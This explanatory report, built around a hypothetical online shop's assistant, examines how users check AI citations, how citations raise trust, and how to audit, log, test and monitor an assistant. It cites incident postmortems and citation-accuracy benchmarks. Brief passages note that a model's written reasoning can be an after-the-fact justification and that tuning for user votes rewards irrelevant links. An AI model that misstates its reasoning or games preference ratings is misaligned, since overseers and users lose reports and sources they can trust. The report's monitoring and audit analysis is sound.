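*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed mock-ups to eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. The users tended to prefer excerpts tied to particular claims, which take less effort to check than a bare link. Similarly, Slobodkin's raters checked short quotations faster than whole documents, but they were assigned to check, unlike most customers.

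### How often people look

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing records from 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

The second comparison doesn't prove that summaries halve clicking, because Google shows them more often for long searches and for questions. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page in March. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also reports a click rate of about 1% for the summaries' sources, but it apparently draws on the same panel, so it isn't independent confirmation.

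Many searches don't need checking, so experiments that give people a reason to check are more informative. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from the nine assistants. Even so, the rates of hovering over references and clicking on them were low. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for assistants with poor references.

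In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 people use a chatbot to research a short essay on a contested question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. Each person saw either no sources or one of four source displays. People hovered over sources about 27 times on average when the full list stood below each reply, 24 times when it was in a sidebar, five times when sources were on cards that appeared on hovering, and four times when people had to open the list. Some of that difference may come from cursors crossing the visible cards by accident.

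Clicks were rare with every display, ranging from 0.32 per person for the hover cards to 0.85 for the list that people had to open. The hover cards may have had the fewest clicks because the preview already told people what they wanted to know. A team that counted only clicks could therefore reject a display that makes checking easier.

The sidebar also moved people further toward agreeing with the proposition they were researching than a chat without sources did. This looks more like persuasion than learning, because people with the sidebar reported learning less unless the chat included many citations. But these results are hard to interpret because He and Liu's statistical model holds hovering and clicking constant, even though the display affects both.

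People say they are more careful than this. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, and about 95% said they verified answers some of the time. The survey and the browsing records can both be right, because someone who checks one answer in a hundred also checks "some of the time", so asking customers whether they check sources won't tell Brindle much.

### Links that raise trust without being opened

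*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations make people trust an answer more. In March 2024, 303 people each put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had no citations, one or five. The cited web pages were relevant for some people and picked at random from earlier participants' questions for others. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

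The citations appeared as bare numbers, and people had to hover over a number to see the web address. They did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Those who checked tended to give lower ratings, perhaps because skeptical people check more.

Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.27 points less, a gain of about 0.13. They don't report a test of whether that gain differs from zero. They do compare random citations with none for the answers that people checked, and found no gain in trust.

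The 0.27-point penalty for random citations is puzzling, because people could discover that a citation was random only by hovering over it. They checked a tenth of the answers, so if the whole penalty came from those, it would have to be about 2.7 points on each. Yet checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. The published analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes differences between groups look more certain than they are. People shown random citations may simply have had different rating habits from people shown relevant ones.

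A much larger set of votes raises a similar concern. For seven weeks in spring 2025, visitors to a public website asked questions, saw two anonymous answers side by side and voted for the one they preferred. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analyzed about 12,000 votes on 13 models. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score s and sets the chance that answer A beats answer B at

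1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

Answers with more citations tended to score higher. The team then used a language model to label the citations in about 800 conversations as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting and irrelevant citations were associated with similar increases in score, with coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. An answer with one unit more of either type, on the study's normalized scale, would win about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal answer. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

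Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the data are correlational, and answers with many irrelevant links may have been better in other ways. Some of the pages classed as irrelevant were also on related subjects, which a user might reasonably welcome. Still, a company that tuned its assistant to win users' votes would have little reason to remove links that support nothing. Brindle's assistant might even gain votes by attaching the delivery page to every answer.

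### When sources help people catch errors

The best evidence that visible sources can help comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They recorded their analysis plan in advance and gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

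| Theta's answer came with | People's accuracy when Theta was right | People's accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether or not it was right. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. When answers came without an explanation, sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, so people still accepted most of them.

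Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were still right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. People who clicked also spent about twice as long on the task (2.1 minutes against 1.1). Careful people may have clicked more and also done better for other reasons, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

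Kim and colleagues chose sources that were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They expect that broken or useless links would not help and might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the concern about irrelevant citations.

The best display also depends on how often the assistant is right. If Theta is right with probability p, people's overall accuracy is 73.4p + 31.8(1 − p) percent with sources alone and 79.9p + 23.1(1 − p) percent with both, so showing both is better when p is above about 0.57. For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, accuracy is 69.2% with sources alone and 74.2% with both. This assumes that people would treat a better assistant as they treated Theta, which is doubtful, but the calculation shows why the display that helps people catch the most errors doesn't always give them the highest overall accuracy.

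Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were right 30% of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer contained a contradiction, compared with 17% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the result could partly reflect those particular questions. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions.

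### Marks on doubtful claims

A warning can direct readers to the claims that most need checking, but they may believe the warning instead of checking. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people one screenshot each of a chatbot answer about plant care, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave the usual starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, as 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg. Most versions carried an indicator of high or low confidence, whether or not the answer was right.

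On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Right and wrong answers had the same two averages. The arbitrary confidence label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was true, though both effects were small. Source icons also made little difference, but participants saw screenshots and couldn't click on the sources, so the experiment tested only the effect of how sources look.

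The meaning of "confidence" was unclear too. In the interviews, some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that a confident assistant had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. "The linked page does not mention postage" is harder to misunderstand than "70% confident", and it shows the customer what to look for.

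Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain text made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. Choosing a checker's threshold involves a similar tradeoff, but with highlighting, the false alarms also include correct answers that the customer rejects.

### Testing a display

Kim's experiment shows how ratings can mislead a product team. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well it justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. The sources also made people more confident in their own final answers, even though most of those answers were still wrong. User preference and trust are therefore poor measures of whether sources support an answer. Measuring how many errors people catch, how many right answers they reject and how long they take is more useful.

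Suppose Brindle wants to compare links at the end of an answer with quoted passages beside the claims. It could mix correct answers with ones that contain known errors, such as a promise of free return postage that no policy supports. It would then assign shoppers at random to one display and ask what they would do with the drill. Suppose shoppers with end links catch 20% of the wrong answers and reject 5% of the right ones, while shoppers with quoted passages catch 45% and reject 8%. If 100 of 1,000 real answers are wrong, shoppers with quoted passages would catch 25 more errors but also reject 27 more right answers. If only 10 are wrong, they would catch two or three more errors and reject about 30 more right answers.

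The time shoppers take is useful only when considered with the errors they catch, because the fastest shoppers may be those who didn't check the sources. The test itself can also make people more careful. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Their rate of clicking on sources was 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment. A test in which half the answers are wrong may also make shoppers warier than they would be at home.

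Brindle should also report the results separately for each kind of error. Quoted passages may help shoppers notice an invented promise of free postage, but they won't expose the outdated "60 days" answer unless the display also shows that the 2024 policy is no longer in force.

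## Records, monitoring and controlled changes

A customer who reads "60 days" may not learn of the mistake until the shop refuses her return. Brindle then has to work out what the assistant told her, why, and which other customers got the same answer. Brindle can do this only if it stored enough information when the assistant answered.

### Tracing a disputed answer

Suppose Brindle delivered a drill on 1 June 2026. Two days later the customer asked how long she had to return it, and the assistant told her 60 days. She sent it back on 16 July, 45 days after delivery, and staff refused the refund because the policy allows 30. She replied with a screenshot of the chat. The shop's record of the answer has these entries:

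| Item stored | Entry for this answer |
|---|---|
| Question | The customer's exact words, with the date and time |
| Versions | Dated version of the model, version 31 of the instructions, index built on 27 May |
| Search | The query and two passages (2024 policy first, current policy second), each with a time stamp and a fingerprint |
| Tool calls | Order lookup, which returned a delivery date of 1 June |
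| Checker's verdict | "60 days" supported by the 2024 policy, score 0.94 |
| Final text | "60 days", with a link to the 2024 policy |
| Human edits | None |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that software computes from a text. Changing a single letter gives a different string, so two texts with the same fingerprint are almost certainly identical.

An engineer can work backwards through the entries. The final text matches the screenshot, and nobody on the staff edited it. The checker worked correctly, since the 2024 policy does give 60 days. The search should have filtered that policy out, but the stored passages have no status field. The index version comes from a rebuild on 27 May, when a new import script dropped the field. To confirm the cause, the engineer reruns the question several times on the indexes from before and after the rebuild. If the older index gives 30 days and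 the newer one 60, the script caused the error. Brindle can then search its records for every answer since 27 May that cited the same fingerprint.

For an assistant that can take actions, Pan and colleagues would also log the permissions it checked, any changes to its memory, the effects of its actions outside the system and the outcome of any recovery.

Some models return written reasoning with an answer, but this reasoning is also generated text and doesn't establish how the model reached the answer. For example, the model might write that it relied on "the policy currently in force" when it did not. Pan and colleagues warn in their September 2026 review that such reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the conclusion, and that a fluent chain of thought can be a justification after the fact. Brindle can keep the reasoning for leads to investigate, but the rerun is much better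 evidence of the cause.

### Keeping the cited page

Suppose that, after the complaint, staff redirect the 2024 policy's web address to the current policy. Anyone who follows the link from the June chat now reads "30 days", and the assistant seems to have misread the page. The fingerprint proves that the page has changed, but nobody can recover the old text from a fingerprint. Brindle therefore has to store a copy of the page itself.

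It should keep both the text that the model received and the page as a reader would have seen it. The two can differ. For example, text extraction might skip an image banner reading "This policy has been replaced", so the model would not receive a warning that the customer could see.

Archiving doesn't have to take much space. If 5,000 answers cite the same version of the policy, the shop can store it once and put its fingerprint in each of the 5,000 records. Pages from the open web are harder to archive because they change without notice and some sites forbid copying. The assistant has to save each page when it retrieves it, because the text may have changed by the time of the dispute.

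### Showing that nobody altered the record

The customer might reasonably doubt a record that Brindle could have edited after she complained. A hash chain makes such edits visible. Each record's fingerprint covers its own content and the fingerprint of the record before it:

h₄ = H(record 4, h₃),

where H is the function that computes fingerprints. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable chat transcripts, applies this to each pair of question and answer. If someone changes "60" to "30" in the third pair, its recomputed fingerprint no longer matches the one that the fourth pair covers.

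A person who controls the whole file could still alter a record and recompute every later fingerprint, or cut off the last few records. Brindle can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside party every evening. Any later change to that day's records would then conflict with the outside party's copy. But the chain can't prove that a record was true or complete when the software wrote it.

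Logging takes little computing time. Nakrani (2026) reports in *AuditWeave* that his own logging library needs tens of microseconds per event. At 50 microseconds each, logging ten events for each of 50,000 answers would take 25 seconds. The library also detected every alteration in 2,000 randomized trials. As Nakrani acknowledges, this follows from how hash chains work, so the trials mainly show that his code has no obvious bug.

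Brindle knows which model answered only from what the provider reports, so that entry in its record depends on the provider's honesty. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that providers publish a fingerprint of the model they claim to run and store its raw scores for possible next tokens, at about 1 KB per token. An auditor would send ordinary-looking questions, identify itself once the answers arrived, and demand proof that the claimed model had produced them. This requires the provider's cooperation, which a shop of Brindle's size could hardly insist on.

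It is unclear whether any of this makes companies more careful. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a working prototype of a tamper-evident log for training, deployment and monitoring, but leaves to future research whether the prospect of an audit changes anyone's behaviour.

### A common format, and what it leaves out

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes the data software emits about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines field names for model calls, searches and tool calls. The fields cover the provider, settings such as temperature, the number of tokens and any error. Separate fields record the model the developer requested and the model that responded, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", which helps developers notice when a model has been updated under the same name. Wang (2026) reports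 in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions also define a standard event for an evaluator's score, label and explanation. Brindle could use this event to record its checker's verdicts.

With shared names, a company can switch monitoring products and rewrite less of its own code. But the names may still change. Wang, writing for TrueFoundry, which sells compatible software, found that the conventions were still marked "Development" on 21 August 2026 and had no official release.

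The bigger problem for an audit trail is that OpenTelemetry advises against recording instructions, questions or answers unless the developer opts in. The search query and the list of retrieved documents are also optional, and each document needs only an identifier and a relevance score. Brindle could follow OpenTelemetry's conventions fully and still be unable to reconstruct the answer about the drill.

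The defaults are cautious because chats contain names, addresses and sometimes far more private details. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access controls, with only a reference in the monitoring data.

The same separation helps when a customer asks Brindle to delete her chat. If the hash chain contains only fingerprints, the shop can delete the text and leave the chain intact. However, someone could compute the fingerprints of likely messages, such as "Where is my order?", and look for a match. Adding a random string to each text before fingerprinting it prevents this, as long as the shop deletes the string together with the text.

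However chats are stored, deleting them early protects privacy but can destroy records needed for later complaints. If Brindle had deleted every chat after 30 days, the June record would have been gone almost two weeks before the dispute. The shop has to weigh privacy against how late complaints arrive when it decides how long to keep chats, within any limits set by law.

### Testing and releasing changes

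The import script that caused the wrong answer was a routine change, and a regression test could have caught it. A regression test is a fixed test that a team runs after every change to check whether any behaviour has become worse. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects.

Brindle's tests might require the assistant to answer "30 days" and cite the current policy, to decline to answer the question about the prize drill, and to avoid telling a customer that she has no order when the lookup is down. Since answers vary between runs, each question should be run several times. The expected answers also need updating, because if the shop extends the returns period to 45 days, a test that still expects "30 days" would reject the right answer. Changing one thing at a time also helps, because if a new model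 and a new index go live together, a drop in the results could come from either.

A fixed test can't include everything customers will ask, so teams first release a change to a small share of users, which engineers call a canary release. Suppose a new version of Brindle's assistant serves 5% of customers. The shop should randomly assign customers, not individual questions, to a version so that nobody switches versions in the middle of a chat. It can then compare how often, over the same days, each group's drafts are flagged by the checker, questions are declined, tools return errors and customers complain.

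The new version would give about 580 answers in its first week. A fault affecting one answer in 200 would appear in about three of them, which is easy to overlook. Brindle could therefore extend the new version to 25% of customers and wait again before releasing it to everyone.

Software can return to the old version automatically if a measure crosses a set limit, for example if the checker flags twice as many drafts as in the other group over at least 200 answers. This works only if the old model, instructions and index are all still available. Reversing an index also needs care, because if Brindle had published its new policy the same week, going back to last week's index would restore the outdated policy.

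Rollback also can't undo a refund that the assistant has already paid. Pan and colleagues therefore propose routing tool calls and outgoing messages through a separate program that checks them against fixed rules. The assistant couldn't switch this program off. As the risk rises, the response would go from extra logging to pausing the task, then asking a person to confirm, then blocking the action.

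### An error budget

Testing can't eliminate every error, so a team has to decide how many it will accept. An error budget is the number of failures the team tolerates over a period before it stops adding features and works on reliability instead. If Brindle's target is that at most 1% of answers contain an unsupported claim, its budget for a month with 50,000 answers is 500 such answers.

The shop can't check all 50,000 by hand, so it audits 400 randomly chosen live answers and finds unsupported claims in eight. That 2% rate suggests about 1,000 failures in the month, twice the budget, though with a sample of this size the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 500 to 2,000. At 2%, the assistant would use up its monthly budget in 15 days.

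A random audit is needed alongside complaints and the checker's flags, because it can find errors that both miss. People complain only when they notice a problem. A customer who reads "14 days" and keeps a drill she could have returned will probably never write in. The auditors should compare each answer with the archived passages. At four minutes per answer, 400 answers take about 27 hours.

Auditors may want to check a larger share of the answers about refunds, where mistakes cost more. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 answers are about refunds, and the auditors check 200 of them and 200 of the rest. They find 10 failures among the refund answers (5%) and three among the others (1.5%). Applying these rates to all 5,000 refund answers and the 45,000 others gives an estimate of 250 + 675 = 925 failures for the month, or 1.85%. Dividing 13 by 400 would give 3.25%, which is too high because refund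 answers make up half the sample but only a tenth of the month's answers.

A single budget also gives all failures equal weight. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. If 2% of answers fail at an average cost of $1, the expected cost is 2 cents per answer. A new version that fails only 1% of the time would meet the 1% target, but if its failures cost $5 on average because it promises refunds more freely, the shop's expected cost rises to 5 cents per answer.

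Incident counts mean little without the amount of use. If complaints rise from 30 to 45 a month while answers rise from 50,000 to 90,000, the complaint rate has fallen from 0.06% to 0.05%. Pan and colleagues make the same point with self-driving cars. When four companies are ranked by how many times their cars left autonomous mode, the order changes once mileage is taken into account.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

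Large companies with these safeguards still release faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three overlapping faults made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September of that year. The company was already running benchmarks and releasing changes to canary groups first.

| Fault | Began | Effect | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
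| Wrong configuration on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Wrong choice of tokens, confirmed for Haiku 3.5 | 4 September |

The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across servers made it much worse, and at its peak on 31 August it affected 16% of requests in an hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many misrouted messages, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. The share of requests affected does not show how many customers a fault reaches, so Brindle should also count those customers.

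The third fault's history went back to 2024, when Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most likely token. Some calculations ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround that December. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different bug. A fast method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The bug could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. The company switched to an exact method, although it was slightly less efficient.

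Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed these faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. The tests were also noisy. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and scored 20 points lower than normal, the average would fall by only 0.16 points, or fewer than two questions on a test of 1,000. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

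Privacy rules slowed the investigation too. They limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not reported, so many of the bad answers couldn't be examined. Brindle faces the same conflict over its chat records. Anthropic promised better tools for investigating users' reports while preserving privacy, rather than opening up the conversations.

The company also developed tests that better distinguish working from broken systems, added a check for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. The continuous tests address the routing fault most directly, since a test on a separate, correctly configured server would miss it. The case also shows that requesting a fixed version of a model doesn't guarantee consistent quality, because the answers got worse while the model's name stayed the same. Brindle should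 therefore run its regression tests daily, even when it has changed nothing itself.

### Three more changes in 2026

A similar episode followed in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes, including two in March. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the assistant faster, then reversed this on 7 April after users objected. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the assistant seemed forgetful and repetitive until the company fixed the bug on 10 April.

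The third change, released on 16 April, added an instruction to keep final answers within 100 words unless the task needed more. It had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. The company withdrew the change on 20 April. Adding a single sentence to a prompt can therefore require as much testing as changing code.

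The bug that cleared old reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in chats that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that starts a fresh chat each time would miss it. An unrelated change to the display also hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic has since promised to have more employees use the exact public version, run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the instructions, and release risky changes gradually, with a waiting period.

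Both of Anthropic's accounts are useful incident reviews because they give dates, explain why each safeguard failed and list the planned changes. Pan and colleagues recommend a standing process in which a team records each failure, finds its cause, fixes it and compares the failure rate before and after the fix. Neither of Anthropic's accounts includes such a comparison, so outsiders can't tell from the accounts how well the remedies worked. The second episode suggests that better server tests did little to protect against changes in the product.

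A review published afterwards doesn't help people while answers are getting worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, announced on 12 September 2025 that the company had found the causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticizes the company for degrading its coding assistant "silently" for seven weeks the following spring. The criticism is a little unfair about the March change to the default, which Anthropic explained in the product, but it is right that users need to hear about a problem while it is happening. When Brindle traces the "60 days" answers in July, some customers who received them can still return their goods if the shop writes to them straight away.

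## Measuring how well citations support claims

Brindle's monthly audit counts answers with at least one unsupported claim. That count is enough for an error budget, but the engineers can't tell from it whether the assistant attaches bad links or leaves out good ones. Citation precision and citation recall measure these two problems separately.

### Five claims and six citations

Suppose a customer asks how returns work, and the assistant's answer makes five claims, all of which need a source.

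| Claim | Sources cited | Support |
|---|---|---|
| You have 30 days from delivery | Current policy, delivery page | Policy yes, delivery page no |
| The drill must be unused | Current policy | Yes |
| Standard delivery takes three days | Delivery page | Yes |
| Brindle pays the return postage | Current policy, delivery page | Neither |
| Refunds go to the original card | None | None |

Three of the six citations support their claims, so precision is 50%. Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60%. Each row below shows one change to the original answer.

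| Change | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the delivery page from the first claim | 3/5 = 60% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Drop all three bad links | 3/3 = 100% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Drop the only link from the second claim | 2/5 = 40% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Add a supporting link to the refund claim | 4/7 = 57% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Add another supporting link to the second claim | 4/7 = 57% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Delete the postage claim and its links | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |

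Removing citations that don't help support a claim raises precision without affecting recall. Adding a citation raises recall only if the claim wasn't already fully supported. An assistant that cites only when the match is obvious can therefore have perfect precision but poor recall, while one that cites every document for every claim tends to have high recall but poor precision.

When a claim needs two sources together, such as a return deadline based on the order record and the policy, a measure that requires each citation to support the claim alone would mark both as wrong. One workable rule is to accept a citation if it supports the claim alone, or if removing it would leave the claim without full support.

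Published scores don't all follow the same rule, and two precision scores are comparable only if both teams counted the same thing. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, instructs its judge to accept a citation if the passage supports "some key points" of the statement. A sentence promising 30 days and free postage would pass with a link to a policy that gives only the 30 days. Chaganti uses "citation precision" for a different measure, the share of cited papers that also appear in a real article's reference list.

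### What a perfect score can hide

An answer that contained only the second claim and its link would score 100% on both measures, but it wouldn't tell the customer how long she had. To catch omissions, Brindle needs to list the facts a good answer should include and count how many appear.

A citation can also mislead by leaving out context. If a shop's policy says "We pay return postage on faulty goods", a labeller who sees only "We pay return postage" will accept an assistant's false promise that the shop will pay for a customer to return an unused drill. Labellers should therefore see the surrounding text.

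Neither measure covers source quality or truth, so an assistant that cites the outdated 2024 policy can score perfectly and still be wrong. Brindle has to check both separately, for instance by rating each site and asking the assistant questions with known answers.

### From human labels to automatic judges

Rashkin and colleagues asked trained labellers to decide first whether a sentence was clear enough to judge, and then whether the source supported it. The labellers reached moderate to high agreement on chat answers, summaries and descriptions of tables.

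Some disagreement is unavoidable because labellers have different background knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, and the source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films. The times add up to 558, but the labeller has to know that these three films make up the trilogy.

In 2023, the benchmark ALCE automated the judgement of whether citations support claims, with claim-level scores for citation precision and recall. FActScore, from the same year, split long texts into small facts and measured the share that a chosen reference source supported. It didn't check the text's own citations, so it could also score texts that had none.

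Current methods mostly use a large language model as the judge. The judge usually checks first whether a sentence needs a source, so that introductions and transitions don't count against the assistant. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also classifies why support is missing. A claim may have no basis in what the assistant received, rely on uncited material, have no link, or have links that cover only part of it.

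They applied this to AI-Q, a research system from Nvidia in which several models search, take notes and write. The component that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of its errors. Roughly 31% of those errors were claims that the component's inputs didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. A low recall score alone would not have shown that fixing most of these errors required better citations.

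To test their judge, Hirsch and colleagues gave 50 sentences to graduate students. Two people labelled each sentence independently, and a third settled disagreements. The judge chose the same label as the students for 76% of the sentences. With only 50 sentences, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 63% to 86%.

The two students' agreement, before the third stepped in, had a kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

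κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If two raters each judge 90% of claims supported, they will agree on 82% of claims by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so 91% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5. Chaganti's two automatic judges also had a kappa of 0.5, although they agreed on just 75% of claims, because each judged only about half of them supported. A team that reports raw agreement on mostly good citations can therefore make its judge look much better than it is.

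### Working links and unsupported facts

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers compared citations by 14 models. They took 130 research queries from two public benchmarks and had each model search the web and write a cited report. Ordinary software then paired each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages.

Each pair of a sentence and its cited link went through three tests. The first checked whether the link opened. In the second and third, a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A contradicted, missing or uncertain fact scored zero.

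| Model | Queries with a cited report | Links that opened | Relevant pages | Supported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 100% | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 52% |
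| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 84% | 69% | 24% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links opened and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the facts. A reader who opened a link and found a page on the right subject could easily have assumed that it supported the sentence. Newer models weren't always better. Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

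OpenAI's models produced the most citations, while Anthropic's scored higher on factual accuracy. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models trade accuracy for quantity, but these results don't establish that. GPT-5.2 scored higher than three of the five Claude models, and the providers' models differ in many ways besides the number of citations.

The team also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make.

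| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, supported facts | Claude Opus 4.6, supported facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Over the same range, links and relevance stayed above 92%. Supported facts fell by an average of about 42 percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6), which the paper reports as 42%.

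### How far to trust these figures

The study seems to have used fewer than the 130 queries per model that its description suggests. Haiku produced a cited report for 83.3% of queries and Sonnet 4.5 for 96.7%. No whole number out of 130 gives either percentage, but 25 and 29 out of 30 do, and the other models' rates also fit a total of 30. If each model did get 30 queries, Pixtral Large's 51% comes from only five reports.

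The rule for pairing sentences with citations probably lowered the scores. If a passage ended with a citation, the software also paired that citation with every uncited sentence before it in the passage. Suppose Brindle's assistant writes, "Drills make popular gifts. Many shops accept returns. You have 30 days to return yours", with a link to the current policy at the end. The link supports the last sentence, but the software would pair it with all three sentences and record two failures.

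It also tested each citation separately, so a sentence that needed two sources could fail twice. It apparently did not test uncited sentences unless a citation followed them. The fact score is therefore closer to precision than to recall, although it matches neither exactly.

The relevance test used only the first 5,000 characters of a page, perhaps 800 words. The paper mentions no such limit for the fact test, but its pseudocode passes the same page content to both tests, so the limit may have applied to both. If it did, any fact that appeared only after that point would have counted as unsupported.

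Onweller and colleagues calibrated the fact judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements. They don't name the judge or report how often it agreed with the reviewers. Even if it had agreed on 90 of 100, the ten errors could have been mostly false alarms, mostly missed faults or an even mix, each of which would affect the scores differently.

The gap between relevance and support is probably real, since it is large and appears for every model. But the exact percentages are uncertain, and a difference of a few points isn't a good reason for a shop to buy one model over another.

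The paper doesn't give confidence intervals for the search-depth results or the number of pairs at each depth, but the percentages imply minimum sample sizes. With two calls, 78.6% of GPT-5.4's facts were supported, which could be as few as 11 out of 14. With 150 calls, 16.7% were supported and 99.2% of links worked, which requires at least 120 pairs if both tests used the same ones. Even with samples this small, the plausible ranges for supported facts would be about 52–92% with two calls and 11–24% with 150, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

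The evidence for Opus 4.6 is weaker. Its 80% could be four out of five, and its 58% could be 11 out of 19. With around 20 pairs at each end, the 95% interval for the decline would run from a 6-point rise to a 50-point fall. With 50 pairs at each end, it would run from a 4-point fall to a 40-point fall. The scores fall at almost every step, which makes a real decline more likely. But pairs from the same report tend to fail together, so the true intervals would be wider.

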